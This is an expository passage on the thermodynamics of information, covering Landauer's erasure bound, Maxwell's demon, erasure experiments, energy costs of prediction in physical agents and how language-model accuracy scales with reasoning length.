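We cannot tell from choices alone what the effort of deciding consists of. Energy is one candidate, and physics sets a minimum for it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

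### A particle in a box

Imagine a box with a partition across the middle and a single gas particle inside. A particle on the left stores a 0, and a particle on the right stores a 1. To erase the bit, someone who does not know where the particle is must get it to the left side, using the same steps in either case:

1. Remove the partition, so that the particle can wander through the whole box.
2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle.
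3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

The particle keeps bouncing off the piston, so the second step takes work. A one-particle gas in a volume *V* has an average pressure of kT/V, and halving the volume at constant temperature takes

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT\ln 2$$

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Erasing a terabyte at this rate would release 23 billionths of a joule, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a little over two millimetres.

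The box shows only one way to erase a bit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give an argument that covers every way. A memory equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has a physical entropy of k ln 2, and erasing the bit reduces this to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature *T*, they must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

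The heat comes from not knowing the bit's value. Someone who knows that the particle is on the right can trap it between two walls and slide both walls slowly to the left. This never compresses the gas, so it takes no net work.

### Turning information into work

The study of how information relates to heat began with a puzzle in an 1867 letter by James Clerk Maxwell, recounted in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025). Maxwell described a being that watches gas molecules and works a small door between two chambers. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, this "demon" makes one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, which would seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

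In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single particle in a box. The demon inserts a partition, looks to see which side the particle is on, and attaches a weight to the partition so that the particle lifts the weight as it pushes the partition away. This one-particle gas expands from half the box to the whole, drawing kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and turning all of it into work, and the demon can then start again.

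The engine also works with unreliable information. Suppose the demon misreads the particle's side one time in ten. It should let the partition move only until the side it believes holds the particle fills 90% of the box. When the demon is right, the particle does 0.59 kT of work. When it is wrong, the partition squeezes the particle into a tenth of the box, which takes 1.61 kT of work. On average the demon gains 0.37 kT, or 0.53 times kT ln 2. A reading with this error rate carries 0.53 bits of information, the same as a report from the coin caller who misreports one toss in ten, so each bit yields kT ln 2 of work.

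The demon has to give back the work it extracts because it must record what it saw. After one cycle its memory holds a random bit, which the demon must reset before reusing the memory. The reset releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so a complete cycle produces no net work.

Szilard knew that entropy had to rise somewhere in the cycle but did not say at which step, and for decades many physicists blamed the measurement. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that measurement can in principle be done without work, so the entropy must rise when the memory is reset. Oliver Penrose reached the same conclusion independently, according to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014).

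### Computing without erasing

Ordinary computers discard information at almost every step. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally likely, 2 bits go in and 0.81 bits come out. A gate that keeps no other record of its inputs must therefore release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

In 1973 Bennett showed how to avoid this with gates that never lose their inputs. One such gate takes two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it again restores the original pair. A computer built from reversible gates can work as follows:

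1. Run the program and keep a record of every step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which clears the record.

Copying the answer and then running the computation backward leaves the original input, the answer and a clean working memory. If every step is slow enough, the heat released can be as small as the designer likes. In exchange, the computer takes about twice as many steps, needs room for a record of the computation and must run slowly. Erasing a 100-bit answer to reuse its memory still releases at least 100 kT ln 2 of heat, and this minimum is the same even if the computer needed a trillion steps to find the answer.

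Erasing a random bit releases heat but need not dissipate anything. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) points out that a slow, well-designed erasure passes its heat to the surroundings reversibly. In the box, slowly letting the piston back out would return the kT ln 2 of work and leave a random bit again. Intermediate results, however, are not random, because they follow from the input. A computer that erases them without using this fact loses work that it could have saved by running the computation backwards.

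### Erasing one bit in the laboratory

Physicists could not test Landauer's bound until they learned to calculate the work done on a microscopic particle from its recorded path. Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012.

The researchers stored one bit in the position of a silica bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart, creating two wells where the bead could sit. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was above 8 kT, and the bead typically took about 3,000 seconds to hop over it. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier was 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and then restored the barrier. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting.

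Slower pushes lowered the average heat towards 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The extra heat was about 8 kT divided by the length of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push added 0.8 kT. Drag explains this pattern because its force is proportional to speed, so halving the time for a fixed distance doubles the work.

In this first test, the bead sometimes hopped back while the barrier was rising, so at most about 95% of erasures succeeded. The researchers averaged the heat only over runs where the push had moved the bead to the correct side, and they assumed that lowering and raising the barrier added no heat on average.

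Jun and colleagues avoided the hopping with a higher barrier of 13 kT. They photographed a fluorescent particle every hundredth of a second, calculated the force that two wells would exert on it at that position, and applied this force with electrodes. They extrapolated their results to very slow erasure and found that it would take 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle ended up on a random side. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. The control is the best evidence for Landauer's claim, because it shows that the work goes into reducing two possible states to one and not into moving the barrier.

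The bound applies only to the average over many erasures. In both experiments, some individual erasures took less than kT ln 2, and a few drew heat from the water, because random collisions with water molecules sometimes push the particle the right way.

Later experiments were much faster. *Information and thermodynamics: fast and precise approach to Landauer's bound* (2021) describes a memory made from a tiny vibrating cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, in air. Erasure came within 1% of the bound in as little as a tenth of a second. Air causes much less drag than water but carries heat away less efficiently, so fast erasure warms the cantilever, as Dago and Bellon (2021) found in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*. They compare this to compressing the gas in the box too quickly for its heat to escape. The gas gets hotter and pushes back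 harder, so compressing it takes more work. If no heat escapes, the cantilever's temperature doubles and the work rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, trained a neural network on a simulated cantilever to find better ways to erase a bit quickly, then tested them on a real cantilever. An erasure lasting one vibration of the cantilever, about 0.9 milliseconds, took a quarter as much work as the simple method. At high speeds, the learned methods failed between once in 1,000 and once in 100 attempts, while the simple method became useless. They also calculated the minimum work for an idealised fast erasure, about 2.1 kT for one vibration, and their results were not far above it.

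None of these figures include the energy used by the equipment. In a forty-second erasure, the dimmed laser beam that held the bead carried about 0.6 joules, or 2 × 10^20 times the Landauer bound.

### Errors and unexpected inputs

An agent can save heat by erasing less reliably. If an erasure succeeds with probability *p*, the minimum heat is

$$Q_{\min} = kT\left[\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

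This is the rate-distortion curve for the red and green lamp, multiplied by kT ln 2. An erasure that fails 11% of the time has to release only half as much heat as a perfect one, just as an agent that misjudges the lamp 11% of the time needs only half a bit. In the slowest run by Bérut and colleagues, about 80% of erasures succeeded. The minimum heat at that success rate is 0.19 kT, and they measured 0.26 kT.

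A stored bit needs a high energy barrier to keep it from flipping. Dimming the laser lowered the barrier from 8 kT to 2.2 kT and cut the bead's typical wait before crossing it from 3,000 seconds to 10, so each extra kT multiplied the wait by roughly 2.7. At that rate, a bit needs a barrier of about 20 kT to last ten years. A slow enough device can recover the energy it puts into the barrier, but a fast one wastes much of it.

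Dissipation also depends on whether the device suits its inputs. Suppose 90% of the bits to erase are zeros. A box designed for these bits first lets the partition slide until the zero side fills 90% of the volume, which yields 0.37 kT of work on average, as in Szilard's engine. It then removes the partition and compresses the gas. Erasing a bit this way takes a net 0.33 kT on average, compared with 0.69 kT without the sliding step. If the same box is fed fair coin tosses, sliding the partition takes work on average instead of yielding it, and the average total rises to 1.20 kT per bit. A box designed for fair tosses would use 0.69 kT, so the mismatch wastes 0.51 kT.

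Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2016), in *Dependence of dissipation on the initial distribution over states*, proved a general formula for this waste:

$$W_{\text{extra}} = kT\left[D(r_0\,\|\,q_0) - D(r_1\,\|\,q_1)\right]$$

Here *q₀* is the input distribution for which the device dissipates least, *r₀* is the actual input distribution, and *q₁* and *r₁* are the resulting output distributions. *D* is relative entropy in nats. An erased bit is always 0, so the two output distributions are the same and the second term is zero. The first term is the relative entropy of the fair coin with respect to the bent one, which is 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. If a computation is logically reversible, the two terms are equal and the mismatch wastes no energy.

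The formula does not depend on how the device works inside. It covers only the extra dissipation, so a device with perfectly matched inputs may still waste a lot of energy in other ways. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) therefore uses the formula as a lower limit on total dissipation.

*Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of uncertain stochastic processes* (2022) shows that when several users share a computer and each user's inputs lead to the same distribution of outputs, the design that wastes the least energy on average is the one suited to the average of their input distributions. Suppose one user supplies 90% zeros, another supplies 90% ones, and they use an eraser equally often. The best eraser is designed for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it wastes 0.37 kT per bit for each user. This equals kT ln 2 times the mutual information between the user and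 the input, which is 0.53 bits. An agent that uses one default policy for many situations faces the same problem.

### Norton's objections

The philosopher John Norton has criticised Landauer's principle since the late 1990s, at first with John Earman. They objected to using it to rule out Maxwell's demon. They argued that if the demon obeys the second law, it fails by assumption, and talk of information adds nothing to the explanation. If it does not, there is no reason to believe that erasing its memory must release heat.

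Bennett replied in 2003 that Landauer's principle may be a restatement of the second law, but is still useful because it identifies the step at which the heat appears. This seems fair, since the principle cannot independently prove the second law, but an engineer who accepts that law can use the principle to find the minimum heat a memory must give off.

Another of Norton's objections matters more for machines. The proofs rely on steps that produce no entropy, but at the scale of molecules such a step is as likely to run backwards as forwards. Making a step 20 times as likely to finish as to return to its start requires dissipating at least kT ln 20, or about 3 kT, which is more than four times the Landauer bound. If every step of a computation must be driven forward in this way, reversible computers cannot avoid dissipation.

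One possible answer is that a single mechanism can push many bits through a step together, so that they share the 3 kT. The experiments confirm that the work done on the particle can come close to kT ln 2, but they do not settle the matter because they do not count the energy used by the lasers and computers that pushed it.

### Blank memory as fuel

How much energy a learner seems to need depends on what one counts. Takahashi and Hayashi imagine a learner that stores *n* bits about its surroundings in *n* blank bits of memory. For each one, it uses a reversible gate that flips the blank bit if the bit being copied is 1. Since a blank bit is always 0, it becomes an exact copy. The learner gains up to *n* bits of information, and if it works slowly enough, it can give off arbitrarily little heat.

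The missing energy was used to clear the memory beforehand. Clearing *n* random bits releases at least *n* kT ln 2 of heat. Blank memory is in effect a fuel. A demon with a supply of it could run Szilard's engine without resetting its records, and would gain kT ln 2 of work for each blank bit it filled.

Takahashi and Hayashi therefore insist that any measure of energy efficiency should account for preparing the memory. They show that a learner that reuses its memory and returns to the same average condition after each round can learn at most one bit per kT ln 2 of heat, or 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. They also recommend reporting how many bits the learner gains per second, because a learner that saves energy by working extremely slowly may be useless.

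One example compares two language models from the same family, one with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other with a billion. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more. It could compress a billion tokens of text into 450 million fewer bits than the smaller one could, a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure depends heavily on the amount of text chosen for the test, since ten times as much would make it ten times larger.

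### Ribosomes, brains and chips

Molecular systems come closest to the bound. Ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, decode those instructions with less than about ten times the minimum energy, according to a finding cited in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025).

Electronic chips use far more energy than the bound. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy for switching a single electronic component at about 1,000 kT, which is 1,400 times the bound. A complete calculation uses much more energy than one switch. In a 2026 language-model example, Takahashi and Hayashi assume that a graphics processor performs 2.5 × 10^11 arithmetic operations per joule. This figure, which is not a measurement, implies 4 × 10^-12 joules per operation, or 1.4 billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. An operation that replaced two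 random 16-bit numbers with one would erase at least 16 bits, and the chip would still use nearly 90 million times the minimum for erasing 16 bits.

Reliability accounts for only a small part of this gap. Suppose a chip with 100 billion switches, each operating a billion times a second, can tolerate about one thermal error a year. If the chance of an error falls exponentially with the switching energy, each switch needs about 63 kT, or 91 times the bound. Most of the remaining energy goes into moving data, driving wires and running fast, so better engineering could in principle save much of it.

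The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second at the Landauer bound. A common rough estimate is that the brain's connections pass between 10^14 and 10^15 signals per second, so the brain uses between 7 million and 70 million times as much energy per signal as the bound requires to erase one bit. But nobody knows how many bits the brain erases per signal, and much of its energy goes into keeping cells alive and ready to fire, so this comparison is very loose.

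### Is the cost of deciding a physical cost?

The penalty in the free-energy theory of choice has the same mathematical form as some of these energy requirements, and under the right conditions the two are identical. Suppose an agent's choice mechanism, left alone, settles on either lever half the time. This is its default policy. Deliberation raises the probability of choosing the better lever to 88%, and after the choice the probability drifts back to 50%. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an earlier result that a system relaxing freely in this way dissipates kT times the relative entropy between its starting distribution and the one it settles into. Here the relative entropy is 0.47 bits, so the agent dissipates 1.4 × 10^-21 joules.

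But this minimum energy is far too small to explain the agent's behaviour. At β = 2, each nat of information subtracts half a unit of utility. If the better lever pays €1, that is 50 cents, which buys about 6 million joules of electricity at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The physical minimum for one nat is 4 × 10^-21 joules, more than 10^27 times smaller. An agent limited only by this minimum would almost always pull the better lever. If it pulls the worse one 12% of the time, something else must be limiting it, such as time, attention or the price of computing.

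The agent's actual energy use need not rise and fall with the information cost either. A person who spends one second on the levers uses about 20 joules in the brain, whether they end up at 88% or stay at 50%. Finding the best of a million unsorted options is a 20-bit decision, but a computer that overwrites a 32-bit measurement for each option may erase up to 32 million bits. Reversible computing could avoid most of the heat from those erasures, but it would need more time and memory.

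Researchers therefore cannot derive the value of β for a person or a computer from physics, and have to estimate it from behaviour or from the resources that run short. In living cells the two amounts of energy may be much closer. According to Jun and colleagues, biological systems sense their surroundings and make decisions with energies of 10 to 100 kT. For an agent on that scale, the heat released by processing a few bits could be a noticeable part of the energy it uses.

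## Must an energy-efficient agent predict its surroundings well?

The Landauer bound depends on how many bits an agent erases, regardless of what they represent. When a memory follows a changing signal, what its bits represent also affects how much energy it wastes. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) proves that such a memory wastes energy in proportion to its nonpredictive information, which is the information it holds about the present signal minus the information it holds about the next one. The paper concludes that a system with a memory must be predictive to reach the highest possible energy efficiency.

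Their proof assumes that the memory does not influence the signal. A thermometer nearly meets this condition, but an animal that turns its head to look at something does not. Fiderer and colleagues found that when an agent's actions affect what it sees next, the most efficient agent may have to forget information that would help it predict.

### Why useless information wastes energy

Consider a molecule on the surface of a cell whose shape depends on the concentration of some chemical outside. The concentration is the signal, *x*, and the molecule's shape, *s*, serves as a memory of it. Still and colleagues divide time into steps with two parts:

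1. The signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ while the memory stays in state $s_t$. The energy of each state depends on the signal, so the change does work on the memory.
2. The memory moves towards equilibrium with the new signal and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

The dissipation in the first part is the average work minus the rise in the memory's free energy, the part of its energy that someone could in principle turn back into work. (This is the free energy of a physical system, not the decision free energy of a choosing agent.) With entropy in nats, its average is

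$$F = E[\text{energy}] - kT\,H(s\mid x)$$

The memory's state does not change in the first part, so the work equals the rise in average energy. When we subtract the rise in free energy from the work, the energies cancel and only the entropies remain:

$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT\,[H(s_t\mid x_{t+1}) - H(s_t\mid x_t)]$$

Adding and subtracting $H(s_t)$ turns the two entropies into mutual information:

$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT\,[I(s_t;x_t) - I(s_t;x_{t+1})]$$

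The first term is the information the memory holds about the present signal, and the second is the information it holds about the next signal. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia".

Szilard's engine helps explain the result. Someone who knows the signal but cannot see the memory can use the signal to guess the memory's state, and the more accurate the guess, the more work they can extract. When the signal changes, the guess usually becomes less accurate, so they can extract less.

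The derivation also assumes that the memory starts in equilibrium, stays in contact with surroundings at one temperature, and moves to a new state that depends only on its current state and the current signal. The signal can follow any random process.

### A signal that flips

Suppose a signal has two values and flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and a memory copies it with a 5% error rate. The memory holds 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits about the present signal, where *h*(*p*) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The memory matches the next signal with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, because either the copy is right and the signal stays the same, or the copy is wrong and the signal flips. It therefore holds 1 − h(0.14) = 0.42 bits about the next signal. The other 0.30 bits are nonpredictive, and at room temperature they waste about 8.6 × 10^-22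 joules per step.

| Copying errors | Bits about the present | Bits about the next step | Energy wasted per step (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 3.0 × 10^-22 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 8.6 × 10^-22 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.53 | 1.3 × 10^-21 |

In this table the better predictors waste more energy, and the memory that ignores the signal wastes none. Energy efficiency alone therefore does not require an agent to predict anything. The result is about how an agent should use whatever memory it has. Suppose the signal also includes a fresh coin toss at every step. A one-bit memory that copies the coin perfectly wastes one bit per step and predicts nothing, while one that copies the original part of the signal wastes 0.47 bits and predicts 0.53 bits.

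The formula covers only the dissipation at the moment when the signal changes. To find the total dissipation, suppose the memory has two states, and the one matching the signal has lower energy. An error rate of 5% at equilibrium requires an energy gap of kT ln 19, or 2.94 kT. When the signal flips, the probability that the memory matches it drops from 95% to 5%, which raises the average energy by 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65 kT. The signal flips on one step in ten, so it does an average of 0.265 kT of work per step, all of which eventually becomes heat. Nonpredictive information accounts for 0.206 kT of this, and the memory dissipates the remaining 0.059 kT as it settles into its new equilibrium.

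Still and colleagues prove that settling can only add to the energy dissipated, so the total nonpredictive information over a whole run sets a minimum for the total dissipation. If the memory also erases information, it releases heat of at least kT times the sum of the erased and nonpredictive information, both measured in nats.

This minimum can be far below the actual waste. If the error rate in the example falls to 0.1%, nonpredictive information accounts for less than half of the dissipation. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) simulates a sensor molecule that opens when two molecules of a chemical bind to it at once, while the chemical's concentration alternates between a low and a high level. Nonpredictive information accounts for about a quarter of that sensor's dissipation. The paper points out that nobody had shown how close the minimum comes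 to a sensor's real power use.

They also varied the number of molecules that must bind together. A higher number makes the sensor more switch-like, which improves its predictions but uses more power. Prediction levels off while power keeps rising roughly linearly, so they suggest that a sensor needing about five molecules may be preferable to one needing ten or more. If a cell gained energy from good predictions and adjusted this number through small improvements, the number would jump once predictions became valuable enough, then stay high even after their value had fallen well below that point. The sensor could then look wasteful in its present surroundings, even though each adjustment had improved the cell's energy balance.

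### When a slow sensor predicts better

Still and colleagues measure prediction one step ahead, but an organism often needs to look further. Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2013), in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing*, modelled receptors that bind and release a chemical whose concentration rises and falls in a regular cycle. Let *m* be the rate at which receptors release the chemical divided by the signal's angular frequency, so a high *m* means a fast sensor. The heat per cycle is proportional to m/(1 + m²). For small swings in concentration, the information that the number of bound receptors gives about the concentration a time τ later is proportional to

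$$\left[\frac{m^2\cos\omega\tau - m\sin\omega\tau}{1+m^2}\right]^2$$

where ω is the angular frequency. The table gives the heat relative to its maximum, and the information relative to what a perfectly tracking sensor has about the present.

| Speed *m* | Heat per cycle | Information about the present | Information about a quarter-cycle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
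| 5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An infinitely fast sensor tracks the present best and dissipates nothing, but the sensor that best predicts a quarter of a cycle ahead is the one that dissipates most. Becker and colleagues found that a slower sensor predicts better than one that tracks perfectly once the forecast reaches about a fifth of a cycle ahead.

The slower sensor predicts better because its reading depends on whether the signal is rising or falling. The concentration passes through its average level twice per cycle, once on the way up and once on the way down. A perfect tracker gives the same reading both times, so its reading does not reveal whether a peak or a trough comes next. A slower sensor lags behind the concentration, so it reads low on the way up and high on the way down. This lag causes both the heat and the better forecast, so the heat does not itself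 improve the forecast.

This does not contradict the 2012 result. Becker and colleagues checked that for very short forecasts, their sensor loses information no faster than Still and colleagues' formula allows. The advantage they found for a slow sensor exists for signals that switch at fairly regular intervals, but not for signals whose future depends only on their present value, such as the flipping signal above.

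Becker and colleagues suggest that sea urchin sperm may use this kind of prediction. The sperm swim in a helix towards higher concentrations of a chemical, so the concentration around them rises and falls. They respond about 0.4 of a cycle after each peak, and their receptors have an estimated speed of *m* ≈ 0.5. By the small-swing formula, receptors that slow would have only about a quarter as much information at that range as perfect trackers, so the example is weak evidence unless the swings are large.

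### Patterns that an agent writes or reads

Prediction can also provide energy. Garner, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation*, describe a row of one-particle boxes like Szilard's, in which each particle tends to be on the same side as the one before. If the sides match 90% of the time, an agent that remembers the previous box can extract an average of 0.53 kT ln 2 of work per box, while an agent that ignores the pattern gets none. They also show that all memories that hold everything useful for prediction, but no advance knowledge of the sequence, allow the same amount of work, so an agent that reads a pattern gains no extra work by choosing the most compact of them.

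The choice does matter for a machine that writes a pattern. Suppose a machine produces the same 90% sequence by remembering its last symbol and writing the opposite one time in ten. It then stores the new symbol in place of the old one. The new symbol leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the old one, so each replacement wastes at least 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy.

Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, generalises this. The minimum waste is proportional to the information that a machine stores about the pattern's past, never expresses in its future output, and then discards. The machine can sometimes avoid this waste by working one symbol ahead. It holds the next symbol in memory, generates the one after it, and then moves the held symbol onto the tape, so it has nothing to discard. For some patterns, working any finite number of symbols ahead still leaves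 some waste, but working far enough ahead makes it as small as the designer likes.

A memory that only receives an outside signal cannot use this method, because it does not control what comes next. Garner's bound is the same as that of Still and colleagues for a memory that reads a signal one step at a time and predicts it as well as possible. His models need enough memory to capture the pattern fully, so they do not cover agents that must accept errors because their memories are too small.

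### When the agent's actions matter

Fiderer and colleagues' agent can both read and write. In each round it receives a physical register whose state is its observation, *S*. It updates its memory, *M*, and returns the register in a new state, its action, *A*. The environment then turns that action into the next observation.

By the second law, the work that the agent can extract in a round is at most the increase in the joint entropy of its memory and the register. Over many rounds the memory's own entropy cancels out, because a finite memory cannot keep gaining entropy. This leaves the work rate

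$$W = H(A\mid M) - H(S\mid M)$$

averaged over rounds, in units of kT ln 2. Here *M* is the agent's memory after it has acted but before it sees the result. The agent does well if it can predict its observations but its memory reveals little about the action it has just taken. Szilard's demon gains work in the same way, since it starts with a particle on a known side and ends with one that could be anywhere. The highest work rate that any agent can approach in a given environment is that environment's work capacity.

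If actions do not affect later observations, the agent is in the same position as one reading a row of boxes. Its work rate is then

$$W = H(A\mid M) - h_S - \text{predictive gap}$$

where $h_S$ is the average uncertainty about the next observation that remains even when the whole past is known. The predictive gap is the useful information about the next observation that the past contains but the memory lacks. The agent cannot change $h_S$, so it should choose its actions completely at random, forget them, and make the gap as small as it can. Fiderer and colleagues prove that for any memory size, the most efficient agents are exactly those that do all of this. Forgetting their actions does not harm their predictions, because the actions have no effect on what they see.

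Saving energy and predicting well can conflict when an agent's actions affect what it observes. Fiderer and colleagues prove this with an environment that has no memory. Action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to observation 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, an agent must remember which action it took. The table compares four agents.

| Agent | $H(A\mid M)$ | $H(S\mid M)$ | Work per round (kT ln 2) |
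|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random and remembers the action | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Always takes action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at random and forgets the action | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Takes action 0 71% of the time and forgets it | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Remembering a random action saves some work by reducing the agent's uncertainty about its next observation by 0.31 bits, but it loses more by removing a full bit of uncertainty about the action. A maximally predictive agent in this environment knows its own action completely, so its work rate can never be positive. The work capacity is 0.272 kT ln 2 per round, or about 7.8 × 10^-22 joules at room temperature. An agent reaches it by taking action 0 with probability 1/√2 and keeping no memory. Completely random actions yield less work because the resulting observations are harder to predict.

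### Turning up the feedback

In another example, Fiderer and colleagues use a parameter *r* to vary how strongly actions affect observations. An observation of 1 is always followed by a 0. After a 0, the next observation is another 0 with probability (1 + *r*)/2 if the agent takes action 0, and (1 − *r*)/2 if it takes action 1. The agent's actions have no effect when *r* is 0, and they determine what follows a 0 when *r* is 1.

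With no feedback, the work capacity is ⅓ kT ln 2, and a maximally predictive agent reaches it by remembering the last observation. An agent without memory gets only 0.08 kT ln 2. With any value of *r* between 0 and 1, the best work rate of a maximally predictive agent is

$$W = \frac{\rho - h(\rho)}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

As *r* approaches zero, this tends to −⅓, so even very weak feedback turns the predictive agent's gain into an equally large loss. This is because, if actions affect observations even slightly, a maximally predictive agent has to remember its action whenever the last observation was a 0.

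Perfect prediction is a demanding standard, however. An agent that acts at random, forgets its actions and remembers only its last observation gains ⅓ kT ln 2 whatever the value of *r*, because the effects of its two actions average out.

| Feedback *r* | Best maximally predictive agent (kT ln 2) | Random agent that remembers its last observation (kT ln 2) | Random agent's predictive gap (bits) |
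|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.29 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

At *r* = 0.1, the random agent's prediction is only 0.005 bits below the maximum, yet it does far better than any maximally predictive agent. An efficient agent can therefore still predict well when feedback is weak, though not perfectly. Efficiency and prediction conflict more when actions strongly affect the outcome but do not fully determine it.

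For these intermediate cases, Fiderer and colleagues searched numerically for the most efficient agents with two, three and four memory states. These agents predicted better than agents without memory but worse than maximally predictive ones, and those with three or four states were no more efficient than those with two. At *r* = 1, a maximally predictive agent is again the most efficient. It can remember that a 0 is coming without remembering which action it took, because either action can precede a 0. Feedback alone can therefore make prediction inefficient, as the theorem shows, but it does not always do so.

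### From ideal agents to real machines

Like the Landauer bound, these minimum energies are tiny compared with what a chip uses. A computer that held a gigabyte of completely nonpredictive information at every step would have to waste at least 2.3 × 10^-11 joules per step, about as much energy as six arithmetic operations on the graphics processor in Takahashi and Hayashi's example. Making its memory perfectly predictive would not noticeably reduce its electricity use, and a machine's low power use is no evidence of how well it predicts. Fiderer and colleagues expect their results to matter for AI systems only as those systems approach thermodynamic limits.

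In cells the comparison is closer. Still and colleagues note that a molecule of ATP, which fuels many molecular machines, releases about 20 kT. The flipping signal's memory wastes about 0.2 kT per step through nonpredictive information, so a hundred steps would waste about as much energy as one ATP molecule releases. As evidence that evolution favours efficiency, Still and colleagues cite molecular motors that convert nearly all of their fuel's energy into motion, but this doesn't show that the motors predict anything.

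Both theories also leave out the work of learning. Still and colleagues' memory follows fixed rules, and Fiderer and colleagues' agent starts with a complete description of itself and its environment, stored in a permanent memory that the work rate doesn't count. The work rate also excludes any work the environment uses to turn disordered actions into more orderly observations. The agent can in principle recover all of that work if the environment has no memory, but Fiderer and colleagues do not know whether this is also true of environments with memory.

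Finally, the agent that Fiderer and colleagues study aims only to extract work from its observations. Most real agents get their energy elsewhere and use it to pursue other goals, a case they leave to future research. Forgetting an action before seeing its result may be efficient for an agent that gets its energy from the difference in entropy, but a robot that did this could never learn which of two levers gives a reward.

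## How do present AI models trade computation and memory for accuracy?

A language model generates text one token at a time and does a similar amount of arithmetic for each token. It can do more computation on a question by generating a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text, before its answer. The model uses this text as it generates more, so the chain also stores intermediate results. The chain adds no information about the problem in Shannon's sense, just as factoring a known number adds no information about that number.

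Developers can also change how many parameters a model has and how precisely it stores them, and limit how much of the earlier text it keeps.

### Accuracy and reasoning length

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning length by giving models the same mathematics problems with 31 different instructions about how to write out the reasoning. The table shows results for four of these instructions, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 500 multiple-choice problems.

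| Instruction | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Points gained per 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 9 | 41.8% | – |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 78.8% | 20.6 |
| Be concise | 415 | 80.4% | 0.7 |
| Think step by step | 585 | 80.8% | 0.2 |

The first 180 tokens of reasoning nearly doubled the model's accuracy. The next 400 added two percentage points, or ten problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Most of the 31 instructions gave results close to a single curve of accuracy against reasoning length, so the length of the reasoning mattered more than its style.

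The accuracy gained per reasoning token can rise before it falls. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model solved 3% of the problems with a budget of 2,048 reasoning tokens, 14% with 4,063 and 46% with 11,896. The first 2,048 tokens therefore added 1.5 percentage points per thousand tokens, the next 2,000 or so added 5.5, and the rest added 4.1. By contrast, on the rate-distortion curve for the red and green lamp, the first bits are always the most valuable.

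*DART* (2025) describes a similar curve for individual problems. Accuracy stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off, because a partial solution usually gets no credit. The average curve depends on the mix of problems. If most are easy, most of the climbs happen early, and returns seem to diminish from the start.

### The shortest sufficient chain

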